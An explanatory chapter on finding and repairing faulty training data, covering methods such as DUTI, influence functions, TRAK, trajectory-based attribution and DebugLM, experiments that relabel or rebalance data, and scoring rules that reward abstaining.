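After developers confirm that a slice has high error, thousands of training examples could still be responsible, too many to read. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, so developers can start with the examples most likely to be responsible. Another approach is to find training labels that conflict with a debugging set.

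### From a few trusted cases to wrong labels

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) illustrates the second approach with an invented hiring record from the world of Harry Potter. Each student has one score for magical ancestry and one for education, and the label is whether the Ministry of Magic hired them. A fair rule would hire everyone with an education score above 0.5, but the Ministry turned down well-educated students from non-magical families. A model trained on the record learns this bias, which would raise its score on a held-out test from the same record. An expert then classifies two more students by the fair rule, and the model's answers for them reveal the problem because they conflict with the expert's.

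Two trusted cases are too few to train a model on, since many different rules would fit them, but the team's algorithm, DUTI, can use them to find wrong labels in the old record. Its inputs are the training set, the trusted cases (each weighted by the expert's confidence) and the learning algorithm. It searches for the fewest label changes after which a retrained model would match both the trusted cases and the changed labels. The model has to match the changed labels too because a single label changed next to a trusted case would conflict with its neighbours.

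Trying every combination is impossible. A training set with 340 yes-or-no labels has $2^{340}$ possible relabellings, and each would need its own training run. DUTI therefore lets labels change by degrees. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that training example $i$ gives to label $j$, with the weights for each example adding up to 1, and let $f_w$ be the model that results from training with those weights. DUTI minimises

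$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}c_k\,\ell(f_w(x'_k),y'_k)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_j w_{ij}\,\ell(f_w(x_i),j)+\gamma\,(1-w_{i,y_i})\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the $m$ trusted cases $(x'_k,y'_k)$, weighted by the expert's confidence $c_k$. The sum over $j$ in the brackets is the loss on one of the $n$ training examples with its new label weights. The other term in the brackets is a penalty, scaled by $\gamma$, for moving weight away from the example's original label $y_i$.

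Changing the label weights also changes the trained model, so each new set of weights requires retraining. DUTI assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero. This condition determines how the model would change if one label weight changed slightly. The algorithm can then follow the gradient of its own objective to improve all the label weights together, rather than searching blindly.

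DUTI ranks suspect examples by how early it flags them. It starts with the largest penalty at which any label changes, then halves the penalty repeatedly. In each round it flags the examples whose largest weight has moved to a new label. It stops once it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to check. The expert then examines them in order, with DUTI's new label as a suggested correction.

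### What DUTI found, and when it fails

In one artificial test, DUTI used a few trusted points to find errors that were not close to them. Of 100 points along a curve, 24 had wrong values, and three trusted points lay near one side of the faulty stretch. The 25 points DUTI ranked as most suspicious covered the whole stretch. Two simpler methods flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half of the faults.

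The team also used three real data sets, with simulated faults:

| Data set | Training examples | Wrong labels | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Personal incomes | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Images of digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

On the loan and income data, DUTI gave fewer false alarms than three other methods for the same share of faults found. One was influence functions, described below, and another flagged examples whose label differed from that of the nearest trusted case. The third looked for labels inconsistent with their neighbours, and had an advantage because it was given the true number of errors. On the digits, DUTI was only slightly better than influence functions at finding wrong labels, but clearly better at proposing the right ones. It corrected more than half of the 133 wrong labels in under 200 attempts. Checking 200 of the 400 images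 at random would also find about half of the wrong labels, but wouldn't suggest corrections.

The simulated faults are a weak point. For the loans, Zhang and colleagues trained a reference model on 620 applicants over the age of 25 and counted a label as wrong if it contradicted that model. The reference model presumably made some mistakes, so a few of the 96 "wrong" labels may have been right. For the digits, a neural network labelled blurred copies of the images to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight.

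DUTI also requires a strongly convex training loss, which guarantees a single minimum. Large neural networks don't have such a loss, and the experiments used much simpler models. The 2018 version could handle only a few thousand training examples because it had to retrain the model at every step.

The choice of trusted cases matters too. In the hiring example, the expert might have picked two students from old magical families, one well educated and hired, the other uneducated and rejected. Both labels would be correct, but the biased model would already predict them, so DUTI could not use them to find errors in the training data.

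### Influence functions

Influence functions address a narrower question: how would the loss on one test case change if a particular training example had been absent? Retraining would answer it, but for the 20,000 X-rays of the earlier example that would take 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation from 1970s and 1980s statistics that needs no retraining. If $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained model's parameters and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ those it would have had without example $z$, then

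$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\ \approx\ \frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how strongly that example pushes each parameter to change, and tends to be large for examples the model fits badly. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ is large in directions that few examples constrain, so a single example can change the parameters a lot in those directions. The first gradient measures how much the test case's loss depends on each parameter. If the result is positive, removing $z$ would increase that loss, so $z$ was helpful. A negative result means $z$ was harmful.

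Suppose a model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for 10 days, the average of 100 training records, and its loss is half the squared error. One of those patients stayed for 30 days, and the test patient stayed for 8. The gradients are $10-8=2$ for the test patient and $10-30=-20$ for the training record, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the record would change the test loss by $2\times(-20)/100=-0.40$. Removing it and recalculating the average changes the loss by $-0.38$.

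The approximation is much worse for groups of records. If 20 of the 100 records give stays of 30 days, adding up their separate influences predicts that removing them all would lower the test loss by 8, which is impossible because the loss is only 2. Removing them would actually lower the average to 5 days and raise the loss to 4.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction for such cases, which improved the estimates for linear models.

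The theory behind influence functions, like DUTI, assumes a convex loss and a model that has reached the minimum. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small neural network that met neither condition, with 2,616 parameters and training that had not fully converged. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86. The method is harder to apply to larger networks because the assumptions fail more badly and because $H$ has one row and one column for each parameter.

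### TRAK

The most accurate way to attribute a large network's outputs is to train thousands of networks on different parts of the data and see which examples make a difference. TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, is a much cheaper alternative. It

1. replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters,
2. compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection,
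3. applies a standard leave-one-out formula for linear classifiers,
4. averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data,
5. shrinks all the scores towards zero, so that small ones vanish.

For a single network, step 3 gives training example $i$ the score

$$\tau_i=\phi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

This has the same structure as the influence formula. The compressed gradients $\phi$ replace the full ones, and the matrix $\Phi$ of compressed gradients for all training examples provides a substitute for $H$. Because of the factor $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label, an example the network fits perfectly has no influence. Step 4 uses averaging to reduce the effect of the random seed, since no training example can explain a difference between two networks trained on identical data.

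Park and colleagues tested attribution methods by how well they predict the results of retraining. They drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five models on each. For each test case, they added up the attribution scores of the examples in each half and measured how closely the ranking of the halves by these sums matched their ranking by the models' actual outputs. Their own method, TRAK, did about as well as the best earlier method while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

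Good predictions for random halves do not guarantee that each example's score is accurate. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the first three steps separately in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They found that the leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds an error about as large as the influence it estimates, so the exact ranking of examples can be wrong. But strong influences remain much larger than weak ones unless the projection in step 2 discards too much.

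Their simulation used a model with 200 parameters. They compared the influence of training examples on identical test cases, which is strong, with their influence on unrelated test cases, which is weak. The table gives the 5th percentile of the strong influences divided by the 95th percentile of the weak ones, so a ratio below 1 means that the two groups overlap substantially:

| Method | Ratio of strong to weak |
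|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation only | 1.49 |
| TRAK with 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| TRAK with 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| TRAK with 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| TRAK with 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

The ratio falls because projecting $d$ dimensions down to $k$ multiplies strong influences by about $k/d$ and weak ones by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which shrinks the strong ones more. When $k$ is a tenth of $d$, strong influences shrink to about 10% of their size and weak ones to about 32%. In practice, $k$ is usually a much smaller fraction of $d$, which is safe only if strong influences are far larger than weak ones to begin with.

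The main theorems of Tong and colleagues cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they do not establish how TRAK behaves on most large networks. A test on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. In practice, TRAK is useful for shortlisting suspect training examples, but their order is not very informative.

### Following the training run

Another family of methods takes account of when the model saw each example. Suppose the model trained on example $z$ at step $t^*$ of a run with $T$ steps. Leaving $z$ out of that step would change the test loss by approximately

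$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step alters the small change that omitting $z$ set off. These trajectory-based methods do not assume that the loss is convex or that training has converged.

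The formula does assume plain gradient descent (SGD), but developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps a running record of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the results of actually leaving examples out of a step. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

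| Model | SGD formula, high rate | AdamW formula, high rate | SGD formula, low rate | AdamW formula, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, web text | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the AdamW formula could still be very inaccurate at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. Rounding and other hardware effects added little. In the two digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly at every learning rate. If large language models behave the same way, text from early in pretraining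 will be the hardest to trace. Deng and colleagues did not test models above 1 billion parameters.

Individual training examples may sometimes have little influence on a model's predictions. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a tool that records the gradients for attribution during training, which adds 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters. On a smaller language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, no attribution method's predictions had a rank correlation above about 0.07 with the results of retraining. Nautiyal's explanation is that the pretrained model already had the features it needed and barely depended on any single fine-tuning example.

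Attribution can also be unnecessary for finding mislabeled examples, the task it seems best suited to. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and found that checking the emails with the most influence on their own loss uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest loss. Nautiyal also tested a simpler measure, the size of each example's gradient. Given a randomly chosen wrong label and a randomly chosen correct one, gradient size and self-influence each ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 79% of the time. The two measures must give the same ranking because, without $H^{-1}$, an example's influence on itself is the square of its gradient's size. A TRAK-style correction did slightly worse, at 78%, and the loss alone scored 70%.

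### Training a model to name the source

Developers who control the training run can build in a record of where each example came from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each data set its own tag and train the model on two versions of each example. One version is ordinary, and the other has a special debug token before the question and the data set's tag after the answer. Users then get normal answers, but developers can add the debug token before a question to get a tag along with the answer.

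The team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five data sets, covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to recognise which data set an answer resembled, was right about 98% of the time. The five data sets are so different that telling them apart is fairly easy, and even a simple measure of word overlap was right 94% of the time.

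DebugLM did better in some harder tests. When the researchers turned questions from two of the data sets into multiple choice, with single-letter answers, text matching largely failed but DebugLM still usually gave the right tag. This comparison may be unfair, because the matching methods seem to have used only the answer, while DebugLM could also use the question. On questions that combined two sources, one DebugLM model named both in 99.6% of cases, compared with 95.8% for the classifier. However, each method had ten attempts per question, and was counted as successful if both correct tags appeared at least once, even if wrong tags did too.

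These tests check whether the tag matches the data set a question came from, not whether removing that data set would have changed the answer, which is what attribution usually means. A model could learn to recognise medical advice as a topic without having learned a particular answer from the medical data. Mo and colleagues note that the method can't be applied to a finished model, and that they don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. Within those limits, the method is useful for deciding which data set to inspect. The tags can also switch off a source. When developers put a data set's tag before a question, the models refused almost every question from that data set and almost none from the others.

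### Whether attribution leads to better training data

Developers can't decide what the next model should train on just by knowing which examples shaped the last one. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that text which helped a model acquire an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and text with no effect so far may become useful later. They argue that developers should use attribution to find general properties of useful text, turn those properties into selection rules and test the rules on new data. The rules should then outperform selection methods that need less compute when both approaches get the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rules.

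In 2025, Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a language model with 160 million parameters to training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure. Each document's score had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, including in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

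Even this success does not meet the proposed standard. The researchers used the same text throughout, so the result does not show that the rule works on new text. It also does not show whether a less compute-intensive classifier for toxic words would have done as well for the same total computation. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments, but they say their position would be refuted if attribution-based rules failed to beat less compute-intensive selectors on new text with the same total computation.

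Requiring equal compute is reasonable, especially since gradient size alone did as well as attribution in Nautiyal's test. But attribution can be used for more than choosing pretraining data. A hospital that wants to know why its classifier misreads children's X-rays needs to find the faulty records, even if finding them doesn't help it choose data for another model. A fairer test there would be to compare how many faults a radiologist finds per hour with and without attribution scores.

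### Why missing examples are harder to find

Attribution methods score every training example, and DUTI relabels existing ones, so neither can identify an example that nobody collected. A gap is visible only through its effect on the examples around it.

In one experiment, Koh and Liang started with the records of about 20,000 patients with diabetes, including 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They then removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted. A model trained on the remaining data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace one of these errors and found that the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The influence of the three readmitted children was harmful, and that of the fourth was helpful.

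All four records were correct, however, and deleting the three "harmful" ones would leave the model with only one child to learn from. The error came from the 20 missing records, which had no scores. The result was still useful, because when a few examples have nearly all the influence, the data around them are probably sparse. But someone had to notice that all four records described children and realise that four were too few.

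DUTI can be more misleading in the same situation. If a trusted case lies in a region with little training data, the model may get it wrong even though every training label is correct, and DUTI will then propose changing some of those correct labels. Zhang and colleagues advise experts who find nothing wrong with the flagged labels to suspect sparse data, overfitting or too simple a model. A similar problem arises with facts. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that the texts that most influence a factual answer often do not state the fact. If a language model invents a birthday for someone missing from its training data, attribution might lead to other people's birthdays, and deleting those would not supply the right date.

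Influence functions can help fill a gap once there are candidate examples to choose from. Adding an example has roughly the opposite effect to removing it, so developers can reverse the sign of the formula to estimate which new examples would reduce the error most. Deng and colleagues use a related method during training. They score a random batch of candidates by their estimated effect on the validation loss a few training steps later, and train only on the best. Such a method could select the records of the 20 missing children, but only if those records were already among the candidates.

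## Trials of repairing the training data

Attribution scores and slices only suggest where the training data are at fault. To check, developers have to repair the data, retrain the model and test it again. Extra training of any kind often raises scores, so a gain supports the diagnosis only if the same amount of untargeted data would have helped less. High marks from a language model are also weak evidence of better answers if that model's marks were used as the reward in training.

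### Correcting labels

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which each record contains a conversation, two possible replies and a note of which reply a person preferred. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited 160,800 such records from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. For each record, they found the 15 others with the most similar conversations. They then measured how seeing one of these neighbours as a worked example changed the probability that a language model gave to the recorded preference:

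$$\Delta_{ij}=\log P(y_i\mid x_j,y_j,x_i)-\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a conversation with its two replies, $y_i$ is the recorded preference, and $j$ is the neighbour. $\Delta_{ij}$ measures the neighbour's effect by itself, so it takes much less computation than a full Shapley value.

Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 records whose average change was most unusual for their neighbourhood. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and judged 3,873 records to be wrong, including some of the neighbours. It judged 32% of the flagged records to be wrong, compared with 15% of randomly chosen ones. A similar audit of the test set found a conversation in which someone who has been drinking asks about driving home. The recorded preference was for the reply that suggested trying to drive first.

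The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four versions of the data. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model favours the reply that the person preferred:

| Training data | Records | Accuracy on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,490 | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% |
| Flagged records deleted, without Gemini's check | 152,146 | 68.79% |
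| Wrong preferences reversed, and records deleted if both replies were bad | 159,516 | 68.96% |

The best gain was 0.51 percentage points, or about 44 of the 8,535 test pairs. It would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 500 pairs. Another run with the same repair, on an older version of the training software, gained only 0.10 points. The team also continued training from one mostly trained model, using five random seeds with the repaired data and five with the original. The repaired data gave an average gain of 0.15 points on a test with corrected labels. The repair probably helped, but by less than 0.51 points.

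The gain was larger on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, at 3.6 points, or about five pairs, in the runs with five seeds. But Gemini had also chosen which training labels to reverse, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the flagged test pairs, and all three models agreed on only 48% of them. The experiment also did not test deleting an equal number of randomly chosen records, which would show how much scores vary without a targeted repair.

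The gain may have been small partly because the model had learned few of the wrong labels, which made up only 2.4% of the training data. After training on the original data, the model agreed with just 41% of them, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean sample. The correct records had apparently outweighed them. Correcting labels should help more in a case like Nakkiran and Bansal's, where the errors were concentrated in pictures of cats and the network fitted every wrong label.

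### Giving neglected groups more weight

If the labels are correct but some group is rare, developers can make its examples count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \hat R_g(f)$$

where $\hat R_g(f)$ is the average training loss of group $g$. Take the earlier classifier that errs on 5% of outpatients and 30% of intensive-care patients, or 7.5% overall when 90% of patients are outpatients. Another classifier errs on 8% and 15%, or 8.7% overall. By error rate, ordinary training would favour the first classifier and group-robust training the second. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses as training goes on.

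Sagawa and colleagues developed this method for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They found that it fails if a large network is trained until it fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has almost nothing left to improve, even though the network still does badly on new cases from the rare group. The method worked only when they also limited how closely the network could fit the training data, for example by stopping training early.

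A much simpler remedy is to balance the groups, either by drawing examples from the rare group more often or by discarding examples from the common one. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi and colleagues compared the two approaches on standard image and text data sets with known groups. Balancing did about as well as the specialised methods, and training was faster. They also found that knowing each example's group matters more for choosing the final model than for training it. Developers who have group labels only for their validation set can therefore get much of the benefit.

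Balancing has drawbacks, however. With 900 outpatients and 100 intensive-care patients, discarding outpatients until the groups are equal would leave 200 examples. Repeating the intensive-care patients keeps all the data but adds no new information about intensive care.

### Adding data chosen for a weakness

*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes GoalCover, a tool that checks the data for gaps before training starts. A developer describes what the trained model should do, and a language model splits this goal into subgoals. A version of GPT-4 then rates every training example from 0 to 1 on how well it supports each subgoal. A low average rating for a subgoal indicates a gap.

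To test the tool, the team deleted all examples that contained certain keywords and rated the rest. Deleting health bills from a collection of US legislation, for example, lowered its average rating for healthcare terminology from 0.232 to 0.022. The team reports that, across six such deletions, ratings for the targeted skills fell by 25.6% on average and ratings for other skills by 2.1%. The six reported falls for targeted skills average about 32%, so it is unclear how the team arrived at 25.6%.

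These percentages describe ratings of the data. The team trained no model on the reduced collections, so the experiment does not show that any model lost a skill. Removing the health bills from a collection will necessarily lower its rating for healthcare terminology if the rater can recognise the topic. The experiment confirms that the rater can recognise it, but does not show that a low rating predicts errors.

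A separate experiment did involve training. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model to summarise financial reports, using GPT-5's marks as the reward, and GPT-5 also marked the summaries of 256 test reports:

| Training data | Examples | Average mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Reports that GoalCover rated as suitable | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic examples aimed at the gaps | 2,209 | 4.02 |
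| Original and synthetic | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Suitable and synthetic | 6,584 | 4.20 |

The filtered set is less than half the size of the original, so its advantage can't come from having more data. But the team neither trained on a random set of 4,375 reports nor added 2,209 ordinary reports in place of the synthetic ones. Since GPT-5 set both the reward and the final marks, some of the gain may reflect bias in its scoring. The extra gain from 4.12 to 4.20 is doubtful because, across ten overlapping types of report, adding synthetic examples to the filtered set raised the mark for one type, left three unchanged and lowered six.

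*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents AuditDM, a method for finding weaknesses in models that answer questions about images. It trains a second model, the auditor, to write questions and alter images so that the target model's answer differs from the one that several other models agree on. The target then trains on these examples, with no human labels. Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found the target was wrong in 81% of them. Another 12% of the questions were ambiguous, and 7% could not be answered from the image.

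Training on the auditor's examples raised the accuracy of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, from 67.6% to 75.0% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the same images without the auditor, accuracy rose only to 69.6%. Over the seven benchmarks scored in percent, the average gain was 5.6 points with the auditor and 0.9 without it. The team scored the benchmarks by matching answers to a key, so a language model's bias toward certain answers did not affect the result.

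This is good evidence that the auditor's data were better than ordinary data, but not that finding weaknesses made them better. Some of the models the auditor consulted were stronger than the target, which may have learned more from their answers than it could have from its own. The comparison also used only the original images, while the auditor could create new ones. In another experiment, the accuracy of PaliGemma2-3B on questions about diagrams rose from 76.0% to 85.3%. But the auditor had added one new example for every original one, and there was no control with the same amount of extra data.

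Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) compared equal amounts of targeted and untargeted data in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. They sorted 9,304 mathematics problems from the GSM8K, MathQA and MATH benchmarks by the operations needed to solve them, such as counting or keeping track of several conditions. Their model failed 51% of the problems that involved arithmetic and 76% of those that involved tracking conditions. From a pool of synthetic problems totalling 15 billion tokens, they drew 10 billion tokens that favoured the combinations of operations on which the model was weak. They trained a control model in the same way, except that its 10 billion tokens were drawn from the pool without this preference.

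| Test | Before | Untargeted data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.7% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| MathQA | 52.2% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 41.9% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| AIME 2025, 128 attempts | 6.7% | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2026, 128 attempts | 0% | 6.7% | 26.7% |

AIME is a hard competition for school students, and the model got credit for a problem if any of its 128 attempts was correct. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the targeted data raised the number solved over two years from 4 to 16 out of 60. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, although each version of the model was trained only once. The practical benefit is smaller than it looks, because a single attempt at an AIME 2025 problem still succeeded less than 1% of the time. On the three benchmarks used for the diagnosis, accuracy on problems that involved tracking conditions was 0.2 points lower with the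 targeted data than with untargeted data.

Li and colleagues also describe a failure that no new data would have fixed. After further pretraining, a model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH fell from 47.3% to 25.1%, while its scores on 15 other benchmarks rose. When the team read the model's answers, they found that it often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so the automatic grader rejected the response. The training text marked where each document ended, but the software left those markers out of the loss, so the model had not learned when to stop. When the team included the markers and trained again on the same data, the score rose to 66.4%.

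### Why the repair needs a fresh test

After using a test to find a weakness, developers cannot rely on the same test to show that they have fixed it. Suppose the X-ray classifier errs on 100 of 1,000 images, and the developers put those 100 into a debugging set. They then retrain the classifier with a different random seed, without repairing anything. The new version gets 30 of the 100 right but makes 30 new mistakes on the other 900 images. Its error rate is still 10%, but its accuracy on the debugging set has risen from 0% to 30%.

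A real repair makes the problem worse if the new training examples closely resemble the debugging cases, since the classifier may learn those cases and little else. Developers who try several repairs and keep the one with the best score add the bias of adaptive reuse. Li and colleagues used GSM8K, MathQA and MATH to help determine the targeted data, so their AIME results are better evidence, although AIME was not entirely fresh because the team had already seen the model do badly on it.

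A sound sequence would be to

1. diagnose the fault on a debugging set and write down the suspected cause,
2. repair the training data, and prepare a control version with an equal amount of untargeted data,
3. train both versions in the same way, with several random seeds if possible, and make any remaining choices on a validation set,
4. fix the final models, then score them once on hidden questions that played no part in the earlier steps,
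5. report the results for the repaired group and for the whole target distribution.

The hidden questions should come from new patients, and someone who did not correct the training labels should write the answer key. The test also needs enough cases from the group whose data was repaired. If the repair lowers the error rate for small children from 30% to 20%, a test with 400 of them would measure the improvement to within about 6 percentage points, even if each version were tested on a different 400 children. With 40 children, the margin would be about 19 points, and the test could easily miss the improvement. Once the developers have studied the mistakes on the hidden questions, they can add those questions to the debugging set, but they will need new hidden questions to test the next repair.

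### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Some gaps will remain whatever developers do. A person's birthday may never have been recorded, or an X-ray may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. For arbitrary facts, the singleton-rate bound implies that a calibrated base model will make errors where such gaps remain. A finished model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but most tests don't reward abstaining.

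Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that does. Each question comes with a stated confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p>t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$, and 9 points at $t=0.9$. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models with such rules, notes that the proposal's preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points. With that penalty, answering would have a positive expected score at any confidence above two thirds. The study also uses an equivalent rule without negative marks, in which "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing.

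Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 30 right. Ordinary scoring gives the guessing model 73% and the abstaining model 70%. At $t=0.75$, where each wrong answer loses three points, the abstaining model gets 700 points and the guessing model gets $730-3\times270=-80$. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot change developers' incentives while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to be scored differently.

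The choice of $t$ is partly a value judgement, and it can change which model ranks first. At $t=0.5$, a model with 800 correct and 200 wrong answers ties with one that has 700 correct answers, 100 wrong answers and 200 abstentions. The first model ranks higher if the threshold is lower, and the second ranks higher if it is raised. A wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film, so no single threshold suits every use. Benchmarks could report scores at several thresholds, but this would be less simple than a single ranking.

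The rule also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 95 points out of 100 under ordinary scoring, but only $95-3\times5=80$ at $t=0.75$. Chance also has a larger effect, because a wrong answer scores 4 points less than a correct one instead of 1 point less. For a model that answers everything, this makes the margin of error in points per question four times as wide.

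Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to change what they do. In an experiment called "penalty-blind prompting", *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models the option to say "I don't know" and told them the penalty, which in one version was 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. If a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, it can also abstain often but on the wrong questions. Developers may therefore have to use such penalties in training as well as in tests.

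Abstaining does not fill the gap in the training data, even if the model's threshold is exactly right. If the X-ray classifier abstains on every small child's X-ray, it makes no errors on those X-rays, but a radiologist still has to read them. Developers would therefore need to report how often the model abstains for each group of patients, along with its score.
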